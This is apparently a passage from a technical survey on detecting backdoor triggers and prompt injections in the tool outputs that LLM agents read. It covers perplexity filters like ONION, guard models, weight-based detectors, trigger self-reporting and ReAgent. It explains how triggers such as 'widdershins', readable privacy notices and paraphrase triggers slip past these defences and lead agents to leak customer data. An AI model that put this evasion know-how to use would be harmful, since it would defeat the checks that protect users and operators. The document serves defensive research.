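Scoring a page in short windows keeps a trigger's high perplexity from being averaged out, but the filter still has to tell the trigger from other unusual text. Almost any odd string is suspicious in a typed request, but web pages and API responses contain many that belong there. ONION, the word-by-word filter described earlier, shows the problem clearly because it picks out individual words to remove.

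### ONION on a short prompt

ONION assumes that a trigger doesn't fit the words around it. It deletes each word in turn and scores that word by how much the perplexity falls. It then removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

Suppose a user types "Summarise the widdershins attached report for my manager". "Widdershins", a rare word for anticlockwise, is one of the triggers that Wang and colleagues, the group behind UNMASK, trained into their models. The table shows how ONION would score three of the words, using illustrative surprisals and counting each word as one token.

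| Word deleted | Average surprisal of the rest (nats) | Perplexity | ONION score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 90 | |
| widdershins | 3.0 | 20 | 70 |
| attached | 4.4 | 84 | 6 |
| my | 5.0 | 148 | −58 |

The trigger has a surprisal of 12 nats and makes the next two words harder to predict. Deleting it removes both effects. Deleting "my" raises the perplexity, because "my" was easy to predict and helped to predict "manager". With a threshold of 20, ONION would remove the trigger and leave the user's request intact.

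### The same score on a web page

Now suppose the trigger is in a product listing that a shopping agent retrieves:

```
<li id="5e81c07a" data-sku="QX7T4M">
  <img src="/i/9Jr2LkVw0TzA.jpg">
  <p>A light widdershins shoe for daily running</p>
  <button id="c40b9d17">Add to basket</button>
</li>
```

A short formula helps to compare these strings. Let the page have $n$ tokens with an average surprisal of $\bar{s}$, and let a word $w$ have $k$ tokens with a total surprisal of $S_w$. If deleting $w$ doesn't change the surprisal of the other tokens, its ONION score is

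$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)\left(1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{S_w - k\bar{s}}{n-k}\right)\right).$$

On a long page, $n-k$ is nearly the same for every word, so ONION in effect ranks words by excess surprisal, $S_w - k\bar{s}$, which is each word's total surprisal minus that of $k$ average tokens.

The surprisal of a randomly generated identifier follows from its length and the number of possible characters. A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so eight random digits have a surprisal of $8 \ln 16 \approx 22.2$ nats. The table assumes that the scoring model assigns equal probability to each possible character, that a token covers two characters of an identifier, and that the page averages 3 nats per token.

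| String | Total surprisal (nats) | Tokens | Excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded image name, 12 characters | 49.9 | 6 | 31.9 |
| Product code, 6 characters | 21.5 | 3 | 12.5 |
| Element ID, 8 hexadecimal digits | 22.2 | 4 | 10.2 |
| The trigger "widdershins" | 12.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| An average word | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |

The trigger ranks fifth in this small fragment, behind the image name, the product code and both element IDs. Its exact rank depends on how the scoring model divides text into tokens, which has nothing to do with whether an identifier is dangerous. With one token per character, the IDs and the product code would rank below the trigger, but the image name would still rank above it.

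A real page has far more of these strings. Suppose a filter splits an 8,000-token page into 800 windows, and 16 harmless windows (2%) score higher than the one with the trigger. If the filter deletes the ten highest-scoring windows, the trigger stays in place. To remove it, the filter has to delete at least 17 windows, or 170 tokens.

That is only about 2% of the page, but the agent may need it. Suppose the agent clicks a button by naming its element ID. In the fragment above, any threshold low enough to remove "widdershins" also removes `c40b9d17`. The agent can then see that there is an "Add to basket" button but can't refer to it, so it may guess an ID, click something else or give up. Deletion can also damage a download address or the hash that identifies one version of a program's source code. If another program has to parse the text, deleting a quotation mark or bracket along with the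 word can make the whole response unreadable.

The threshold doesn't carry over from prompts to pages either. On an 8,000-token page with a perplexity of about 20, an excess of 9 nats gives an ONION score of only 0.02, so the threshold of 20 that worked for the short prompt would remove nothing.

### What ONION costs on a long text

For a text of $N$ words, ONION scores the original once and then $N$ shortened copies of $N-1$ words each, so the scoring model processes $N + N(N-1) = N^2$ words. That is 900 words for a 30-word prompt and 64 million for an 8,000-word page, about 71,000 times as many. At an assumed 100,000 words per second, the prompt would take about a hundredth of a second and the page nearly 11 minutes. Filtering 40 such pages for an agent would take about seven hours.

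An operator can avoid most of this computation by dividing the page into 80 pieces of 100 words and running ONION on each, which reduces the total to 800,000 words, or 8 seconds at the same speed. Plain windowed perplexity takes even less computation because it needs only one pass over the page. Shi and colleagues suggest that a good implementation might add none, since a model produces the necessary probabilities as it runs. Neither change affects the ranking problem, because the identifiers in a piece or window remain as unpredictable as before.

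### Results on short user messages

These filters should work best on short messages without markup. Wang and colleagues tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter and ONION on triggers in such messages. The backdoored models were masked diffusion models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. The type of model hardly matters to the results because both filters score only the text. Given the same prompts, each filter gave identical results for two different models.

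In four of the test sets, the trigger was "sudo" at the start of the message, but the attacker had trained the model to do something different in each. In the other tests, the triggers were rare words or symbols at random positions. Each cell for the two filters shows the AUROC and the share of triggered prompts caught at a 5% false positive rate. The last column shows how often ONION's highest-scoring word was the trigger.

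| Trigger and payload | Perplexity filter | ONION | ONION locates the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sudo", malicious code | 0.61, 11% | 0.79, 29% | 84% |
| "sudo", bypassing safety training | 0.74, 28% | 0.90, 51% | 91% |
| "sudo", altered attributes of the answer | 0.64, 14% | 0.80, 19% | 80% |
| "sudo", inserted content | 0.53, 10% | 0.61, 12% | 33% |
| Rare words or symbols, various outputs | about 0.79, 35% | 0.89–0.91, 56–59% | 89–91% |

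Even here, the perplexity filter missed most triggers, and ONION caught more than half only in its better settings. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold using 50 clean prompts, ONION classified between 54% and 75% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

ONION was much better at locating a trigger than at deciding whether a prompt contained one. With the malicious-code backdoor, its top-scoring word was the trigger in 84% of triggered prompts, but it flagged only 29% of those prompts. Clean prompts often contained words that scored just as high for oddness, so a high score did not reliably indicate a trigger. On a web page, ONION would probably no longer locate the trigger reliably either, because the trigger would have to be odder than every identifier on the page.

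The four "sudo" sets use the same trigger in the same position, but ONION's detection rate ranges from 12% to 51%. The difference must come from the prompts around the trigger, since ONION doesn't examine the model's output and the payload therefore can't affect detection. Even for the same trigger, a detection rate measured on one kind of text is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

### Google's tests on retrieved emails

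Google's tests of Gemini are closer to an agent's situation, because the filter scored content an attacker could control, such as a retrieved email, rather than the user's message. Shi and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless emails. They tested it on indirect prompt injections from three automated methods. Beam Search adds a run of unreadable tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write theirs in natural language. The models had no known backdoor, so the results measure how well perplexity detects injections rather than trained triggers.

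| Model | Attack method | Attack success with no defence | Attacks the filter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Beam Search | 84.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Actor Critic | 97.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Beam Search | 99.4% | 68.75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Actor Critic | 98.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TAP | 87.8% | 0% |

Tuning the window size raised detection of Beam Search further, but the table shows zeros for the natural-language injections because they had no run of improbable tokens for a window to detect. These injections also worked about as well as the unreadable ones, so an attacker would lose little by choosing them.

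A later test on Gemini 2.0 confirmed this. With the filter again set to a 1% false positive rate, the best injection still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attackers hadn't optimised it against the filter.

The 1% false positive rate applies only to the emails used to set it. Shi and colleagues expected more false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics but didn't measure them. They warned that one threshold might not suit every kind of content.

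### Triggers that read normally

A backdoor trigger can also be readable. "Sudo" is an odd way to begin a request, but it is one of the most common words on a page of Linux installation instructions because it runs the next command with administrator rights. A perplexity filter that catches it in a prompt would therefore give it a low score on the kind of page a coding agent reads. This backdoor might activate so often that users would notice, but an attacker could choose a rarer phrase that is still predictable in context.

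Chen and colleagues used a bracketed greeting as the trigger that made their models obey an injected instruction. They computed the average perplexity of clean training samples and of poisoned ones, with and without the trigger.

| Scoring model | Clean samples | Poisoned samples with the trigger | Poisoned samples without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1.53 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.96 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
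| Mistral-7B | 2.63 | 1.75 | 1.72 |

Removing the trigger lowered the average perplexity by only 0.03 to 0.06. ONION relies on this difference, so it would have little evidence of a trigger. The poisoned samples also had lower perplexity than the clean ones, so a filter that discards the samples with the highest perplexity would tend to keep the poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to the original instruction, which appears twice in each poisoned sample and is easy to predict the second time.

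These measurements come from training samples, not web pages. When Chen and colleagues attacked the finished models, the retrieved document contained the injected instruction between two triggers but no second copy of the user's request. The low perplexity of the poisoned samples is therefore weak evidence about the perplexity of a poisoned page. The trigger's small effect on perplexity is more likely to carry over to web pages, because the greeting consists of ordinary words and its second copy is predictable from the first. The averages don't show how often ONION would have found the trigger in these samples.

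Some triggers have no particular word for a filter to delete. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite each prompt so that the rewriting itself served as the trigger. The rewritten prompt had to keep its meaning. A strong classifier had to recognise it as triggered, which showed that a victim model could learn the pattern, and a weaker classifier had to miss it. Without the weaker classifier, the rewriting model added the same string to every prompt.

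Such a trigger is spread across the wording, so deleting any one word should change the perplexity no more than it would in ordinary prose. The same is true of the neutral sentence that Pathmanathan and colleagues used for comparison, "Now answer the question." A defender who inspects the training data could notice that sentence because it recurs across many poisoned examples, but a filter that checks one page at run time cannot detect this repetition.

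Those studies put their triggers in prompts, so they don't show how well a paraphrase would work in an observation. The closest evidence for agents is Boisvert and colleagues' WebArena result, in which ordinary-looking text was easier to train as a trigger than random-looking identifiers.

Source code also gives an attacker places to write text that doesn't affect the program, such as comments and unused code. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) used both as triggers, and its attack remained highly effective in 14 of 18 tests against three defences, including ONION. However, the backdoor came from examples in the prompt rather than from training.

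### A scoring model trained on code

GPT-2 was trained mostly on web prose, so part of the problem may be that it assigns high perplexity to HTML and JSON. A scoring model trained on code would be better at predicting closing tags and the colons after field names. This would lower the surprisal of most markup and remove many false alarms caused by brackets, keywords and standard attribute names.

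A better scoring model may help. Wang and colleagues also scored each prompt with the protected model itself, which can predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. On the four "sudo" backdoors, this caught 39% to 80% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 10% to 28% for GPT-2 perplexity. The comparison doesn't show whether the model or the scoring method produced the gain, since both changed, and the prompts weren't pages of markup.

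No amount of training makes a random identifier predictable. For a string $X$ drawn from a known distribution, the average surprisal under any model $p$ is at least the entropy $H(X)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(X)] \geq H(X).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ of eight random hexadecimal digits is 22.2 nats. Even a model that has learned everything about HTML can't get its average total loss on those digits below that. It can predict an identifier only if the identifier isn't random or has already appeared on the page.

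Suppose a code-trained model halves the product listing's average surprisal to 1.5 nats but leaves the trigger at 12. The trigger's excess rises from 9 to 10.5 nats, so it stands out more from ordinary markup. But the excess of each element ID rises from 10.2 to 16.2 nats, so the IDs outrank the trigger by a larger margin than before.

### A baseline for each format

An operator could also set separate thresholds for prose, HTML, JSON and source code. Shi and colleagues warn that one threshold may not fit all content, although they didn't test separate ones.

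The earlier illustrative trigger raises the average in its window to 6.5 nats. Suppose the threshold that flags 1% of clean texts is 5 nats for prose and 8 nats for JSON. If JSON makes up much of what the agent reads, a single threshold has to be close to 8 nats, and the filter misses the trigger in both formats. With separate thresholds, the filter catches the trigger in prose but still misses it in JSON.

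Setting different perplexity thresholds for different formats recovers a useful amount of detection in documentation, emails and articles. But an attacker who can choose where to put the trigger can put it in the format with the higher threshold. Many observations also mix formats. An HTML page can include scripts and JSON, and a JSON response can contain a product description several paragraphs long.

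The filter could also set a separate threshold for each field. It would then score a product description as prose even inside a JSON response, and "widdershins" would stand out again. For an ID field that always contains eight hexadecimal digits, it could check the format instead of the perplexity, and an English word would fail that check.

A format check still misses triggers that have the right format for their field. A trigger made of hexadecimal digits would pass the check and look as random as any real ID. Boisvert and colleagues used random-looking session identifiers as a trigger of this kind, and the model learned them poorly. The check therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. It offers less protection in free-form fields, such as search terms or user names, because almost anything can appear in them.

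### Stripping the markup first

If markup causes the false alarms, the operator could remove it and score only the visible text. In the product listing, this removes all the identifiers and leaves "A light widdershins shoe for daily running" and "Add to basket", so ONION's test would again work roughly as it did on the short prompt.

If only the filter reads the stripped version, a trigger in a hidden element or an attribute still reaches the model unscored, as it would with a prompt-side defence. If the agent also reads only the stripped version, the trigger in the attribute never reaches it, but stripping also removes the button's ID.

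The harness could solve this by replacing each ID with a short label such as "button 3" and keeping a private list that matches labels to IDs. When the agent asks to click button 3, the harness looks up the real ID. This would prevent an attacker from using IDs to carry a trigger, without stopping the agent from clicking. The harness could label links and image addresses in the same way. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested such a system. It would fail on tasks where the agent has to read the address, for example to check where a link leads.

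Stripping helps less with the other things agents read. A JSON response consists mostly of field names and values, so removing the punctuation still leaves the order numbers and hashes. A coding agent needs to read the code itself, so the code can't be stripped as markup. Removing comments would eliminate some triggers, but also the TODO notes that the programmer in the earlier example asked about. In two of Syros and colleagues' repositories, the trigger was a file name, which the agent needs to open the file.

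An operator could combine a code-trained scoring model, separate thresholds and stripping. Suppose this reduces the number of harmless windows ranked above the trigger from 16 to 2. The filter could then remove the trigger by deleting three windows instead of 17, which would damage the page much less. But the two harmless windows would probably contain visible codes, such as a tracking number that the user asked the agent to find. The improvement also applies only to triggers that are odd. "Adidas" is predictable in a list of running shoes, and a better scoring model would assign it an even higher probability.

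## What classifiers and model-based detectors find in tool outputs

Unlike perplexity filters, classifiers built on language models take a text's meaning into account. An operator can run one on every tool output to detect harmful content or instructions aimed at the agent. This can work against prompt injection, because an injection has to tell the agent what to do. But a backdoor trigger needs no instructions, so even a classifier that interpreted a page's meaning perfectly might not flag it.

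### A trigger's meaning is in the weights

The trigger in Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench experiments was a privacy notice in a customer record. The notice mentioned data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR and ended with a reference number. In WebArena, the trigger was a passage about making websites accessible. Neither text contained an instruction or anything harmful. They set off a data leak only because the model had been trained to associate them with leaking data.

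For a model with weights $\theta$, the effect of a trigger $t$ in an observation $o$ is the difference it makes to the probability of the payload:

$$E_\theta(t) = P_\theta(\text{payload} \mid o \text{ with } t) - P_\theta(\text{payload} \mid o \text{ without } t).$$

For the same string $t$, this difference is close to 1 with the backdoored weights $\theta'$ and close to 0 with the original weights $\theta_0$. A classifier computes its score from the observation alone. If two operators' agents read the same customer record containing $t$, and only one of them runs the backdoored model, the classifier returns the same verdict to both and must be wrong for one.

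This argument assumes the classifier has no information about the weights. A list of known triggers would provide some, and an ordinary text search could then find exact matches in any tool output, but such a list is difficult to get.

The argument also assumes that the trigger means nothing by itself, which isn't true of every attack. Chen and colleagues put their bracketed greeting around an explicit instruction, and a classifier could find that instruction without recognising the greeting. A made-up keyword like the one Syros and colleagues used might also stand out, but only as an unusual string, and ordinary pages contain many of those.

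The last assumption is that the classifier reads only the observation. A classifier that also reads the agent's next action can look for the payload, and a call that sends a customer's details to an unknown address is easy to understand.

### Four guard models on poisoned training data

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether guard models could find the poisoned examples in a training set before a developer used it. They tried IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3-8B, ServiceNow's AprielGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. All four screened recorded traces rather than live pages. In the poisoned traces, the harmful call comes straight after the trigger, so these traces contain more evidence of poisoning than a tool output alone would.

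Each table cell gives the share of poisoned examples the guard flagged, then the share of clean examples it flagged.

| Guard model | Privacy notice, τ-Bench | Accessibility text, WebArena | Injected instruction, τ-Bench | Injected instruction, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.19% / 0.62% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
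| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.46% / 9.32% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

When the trigger looked harmless, no guard caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones on both benchmarks. On τ-Bench it reacted to addresses and credit card details, which customer-service tasks normally include.

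Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the guards reject clean and poisoned data at similar rates. AprielGuard is a partial exception, since on WebArena it flagged poisoned examples about five times as often as clean ones. But this would hardly help a developer, because in a training set with 454 poisoned examples among about 45,000 clean ones, AprielGuard would remove roughly 14 poisoned examples and 280 clean ones. About 440 poisoned examples would remain, and the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with all 454 in place.

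The last two columns come from the environment-poisoning experiments, in which an injected instruction also served as the trigger. In WebArena, the injected text told AI agents that a site was unavailable until they registered their goal through an API call. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of these examples with no false alarms, compared with 3.19% when the trigger was the accessibility text. The higher rate fits the argument, because the injected text contained an instruction for the guard to detect. The τ-Bench injection was at least as blatant, since it posed as a system override and forbade the agent to skip a "compliance" call. AprielGuard caught only 9.7% of those examples, so guards can miss text even when its meaning is plain.

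Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged none of the poisoned examples that contained an injection. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injection also manipulated the guards, because the two guards caught slightly more examples when the trigger was harmless. But they caught at most 1% of those examples, so the drop is too small to be much evidence for this explanation.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that an attack would survive screening by the best of these detectors. By their count, AprielGuard would leave 372 of the 1,242 poisoned WebArena examples in the data, although its 69.3% detection rate implies about 381. Both numbers are above 225, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect in their direct-poisoning experiment. However, that experiment used a different trigger, and they didn't retrain a model on the filtered data, so the attack's success rate after screening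 is unknown.

For τ-Bench, they estimate that GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned traces in the data. This is probably an overestimate, because their detection rate counts a flag only if it is on the correct turn. A developer who discarded every flagged trace would also remove poisoned traces flagged on the wrong turn. If the guard flagged half of the poisoned traces, as it did with clean ones, about 100 would remain. But the developer would also lose half of the clean data, so the share of poisoned traces would not change.

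### Guards at run time

Boisvert and colleagues also ran two guards alongside the finished agents. Each guard checked the agent's observations and chosen actions, and ended the task if it flagged either. Granite Guardian looked for jailbreaks, harm and unethical behaviour. LlamaFirewall, a set of filters from Meta, combined the injection detector Prompt Guard 2 with checks for insecure code and hidden characters. The table shows how often the agents still leaked data.

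| Benchmark and trigger | No guard | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, privacy notice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WebArena, accessibility text | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| τ-Bench, injected instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WebArena, injected instruction | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The largest reduction was about seven percentage points. The small increase with Granite Guardian in the last row is within the margin of error.

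LlamaFirewall did better in one setting, where Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on poisoned retail data and tested them on airline tasks. With the 3-billion-parameter model and a poison rate of 50%, it reduced the attack success rate from 54.6% to 36.8%, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it didn't reduce the success rate at any of the three poison rates they tested. LlamaFirewall may help when a backdoor works only some of the time, but a result from one small model is weak evidence for this.

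The triggers' lack of meaning doesn't fully explain these results, because both guards could also see the harmful call. On its own, that call isn't obviously wrong, since agents also send data to outside services for legitimate reasons, such as opening a support ticket or writing to a log. Whether a transfer is harmful depends on the user's request and what has happened so far. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the failures to guards that judge inputs and outputs in isolation. None of the three filters in their LlamaFirewall setup compares an action with the user's request.

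### What prompt-injection tests measure

A high score on a prompt-injection benchmark is weak evidence that a detector can find backdoor triggers, because these benchmarks use injected instructions. Phan and colleagues' evaluation is typical. It uses five fixed attacks and a sixth that adapts to the defence. One of the fixed attacks inserts a plain instruction. The other four use escape characters to break the formatting, tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, imitate new turns of a conversation, or change the topic gradually before giving the instruction. All six attacks contain an instruction, and they succeed when the model obeys it. A detector could therefore score perfectly and still have no reason to flag a trigger that contains no instruction, such as a privacy notice.

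MELON, a defence for tool-using agents that Phan and colleagues used for comparison, might transfer better because it tests the agent's behaviour. It runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden and flags an injection if the model does the same thing, because something in the tool output probably caused it. A backdoor trigger could well produce the same harmful call in both runs, but this is a guess, since Phan and colleagues evaluated MELON on injections. MELON would probably miss a payload that also needs the user's request. For example, an agent that prefers Adidas has no reason to buy shoes when the task is hidden.

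### Signals from inside the suspect model

A detector that examines the suspect model has access to the information that a text classifier lacks. Boisvert and colleagues tested one called Watch the Weights, which starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, reduces this change to a few dominant directions. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, one of these directions should respond to the trigger. While the model runs, the detector measures how strongly the model's activations line up with these directions, and it flags a task if the result is outside the range seen on clean data.

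The detector flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and 100% of clean WebArena samples, so its perfect detection rate is no evidence that it noticed the triggers. Boisvert and colleagues blame the clean data used for calibration. For τ-Bench, this was 1,000 samples from a mixture dominated by general tool calls, and ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal in comparison. Better calibration data might help, but an operator would need clean examples of nearly everything the agent does.

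The method also needs a trustworthy $W_{\text{base}}$. If the backdoor was already in the base model and the operator has no earlier version to subtract instead, $\Delta W$ will not contain the backdoor.

Feng and colleagues looked at the model's output instead. Some detectors for chat models check for unusual confidence, which a backdoored model can show when it produces its payload. Feng and colleagues adapted this idea from a method called CleanGen and compared the average probability of the attacker's target tokens with that of other tokens. The target tokens were only slightly more probable on average, and the difference varied between tasks, even where the attack reliably controlled the agent. The researchers suggest that the signal is weaker because an agent's payload can come several steps after the trigger, mixed in with normal reasoning and tool results.

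A simpler possible explanation is that these were run-time attacks, where the model is only reacting to misleading content and has no memorised payload to assign high probability to. The test is therefore weak evidence about trained backdoors, which might leave a clearer signal. It also separated the attacker's tokens from the rest in advance. A real defender would have to find them among everything the agent writes, including closing brackets and repeated file names, which are also highly probable.

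### Training a model to name its trigger

If operators could learn a backdoor's trigger, they could search for it anywhere. In work from October 2025, Shen and colleagues trained backdoored models to name their own triggers, which gave their guard a list of candidates to match. Models can't normally do this because learning that a trigger leads to bad behaviour doesn't automatically teach them to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger, a limitation known as the reversal curse.

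The first stage of training therefore reverses the original training examples, so that the model reads a response and learns to produce the prompt that led to it. This stage alone barely helped. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the overlap between the model's best guess and the true trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model reads an explanation of backdoors along with a request that meets the attack's conditions but lacks the trigger, such as a harmful request it should refuse. It then proposes a trigger. Shen and colleagues add the proposal to ten requests of the same kind, run them through a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and measure the share $A$ that produce the bad behaviour. With a score $L$ that favours short strings, the reward is

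$$R = \frac{A + A L}{2}.$$

A one-token proposal has $L = 1$, so if it works on eight of the ten requests, its reward is 0.8. A 20-token proposal that works equally often has $L = 0.525$ and a reward of 0.61. A proposal that never works gets a reward of 0, however short it is.

Useful guesses are rare at first, so the training process stores promising ones and reuses them. In a run without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never converged on it. With the store, the reward often jumped within a few training steps. After training, the overlap with the true trigger ranged from 0.54 to 1 across the five backdoors. The lowest score was for a trigger of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked.

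The guard that searched for these proposals caught between 80% and 100% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate. BEAT, another detector that queries the suspect model, adds the incoming message to a harmful request and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. It was much less consistent, catching 100% of triggered prompts for one jailbreak backdoor and 90% for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but no more than 1.5% for the other three backdoors.

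Shen and colleagues didn't test their guard on agents or tool outputs. An exact search for a recovered trigger should work on a tool output of any length. But their guard also counts a match when the trigger's words are scattered through the text, and many long web pages contain all three parts of "Current year: 2024". The guard would need stricter rules for web pages, and it would then miss more of the altered triggers that still activate a backdoor.

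Extracting the trigger from an agent would also be harder. The reward works only if the defender can recognise the bad behaviour, and Shen and colleagues assume the defender knows what the attack does. An operator might think to check for data leaks but not for a preference for one brand of shoes.

A second obstacle is that the defender must have the poisoned training data, because the first stage reverses it. When Shen and colleagues skipped this stage, the reinforcement learning failed. The method therefore suits a company that trained the model itself on data from many sources. Someone who downloads a backdoored checkpoint, as in Syros and colleagues' scenario, usually gets only the weights.

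Training also requires many test responses. It used 100 prompts for ten epochs, with eight proposals per prompt and ten test requests per proposal, for a total of about 80,000 responses. For a backdoor triggered by observations, each response would require an agent run with the proposed trigger in a tool output. At one minute each, the runs would take about 56 days in sequence, although an operator could do many in parallel.

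Where self-report works, it may be more useful for repairing the model than for filtering its input. Shen and colleagues retrained the backdoored models on examples that paired the recovered triggers with safe responses. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 54% to 100%, fell to about 5% or less for all five backdoors. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but in one case the score on a test for excessive refusals fell from 86.8% to 70.4%. Because retraining changes the model's weights, it could also protect against triggers in tool outputs, but they only tested triggers in the prompt.

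### Checking the agent's actions against its task

A defence can also ignore the trigger and look for behaviour that the task doesn't explain. ReAgent, described in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, June 2025), does this by using the agent's own model to make two comparisons.

ReAgent's first check compares each of the agent's actions with the reasoning the agent wrote just before it. Suppose a user asks how often the word "error" appears in a text file. The agent writes that it will read the file, but its command also deletes other files. The deletion doesn't match the reasoning, so ReAgent flags it.

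The second comparison happens after the agent finishes the task. The model reads only the agent's reasoning, guesses what the user asked for, and compares the guess with the real request. If the agent had written that it would count the errors and then delete the files, the guess would include a deletion that the user never requested. An attacker risks detection by the first comparison if the reasoning omits the payload, and by the second if the reasoning includes it.

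Li and colleagues tested ReAgent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, using backdoors that acted with or without matching reasoning. The table gives the range of results for each task.

| Task | Attacks that ReAgent missed | Clean behaviour that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system commands | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database queries | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

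ReAgent did much better than the other defences in the same tests. SelfCheckGPT, which samples several responses and checks whether they agree, missed 52% to 94% of attacks. ReAgent did better still with a stronger model. With GPT-4o on operating system commands, it missed 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of clean behaviour.

ReAgent doesn't need to find the trigger, so in principle it shouldn't matter where the trigger is. But Li and colleagues put all their triggers in the user's request: ".txt" for operating system commands, "update" for databases and "sneaker" for shopping. Observations could make both comparisons harder, because an agent often has good reasons to do things the user didn't mention. If a tool output shows that a form needs a postcode, the agent has to look one up. A backdoored agent could write that a customer record requires a compliance check and then send the data. The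 action would match the reasoning, so the second comparison would have to distinguish the extra step from a normal part of the task.

The second comparison also runs only after the agent has finished, so it could alert the operator to a deletion or a leak but couldn't prevent or undo either one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent struggles when the payload fits the request, as when a backdoored agent buys Adidas shoes for someone who asked for sneakers. One of their reported successes is doubtful for a related reason. The user asked for Stan Smith sneakers, the agent chose an Adidas pair, and ReAgent flagged "Adidas" as suspicious. Stan Smith is an Adidas model, so the agent had bought what the user wanted.

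The judge in these tests was the backdoored model itself. Li and colleagues assume that it can still analyse its own behaviour properly, and their results suggest that it often could, even though the request it checked contained the trigger. An attacker who controls the training could also teach the model to approve its own payload, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. Using another developer's model as the judge would remove this weakness, provided that model didn't have the same backdoor.
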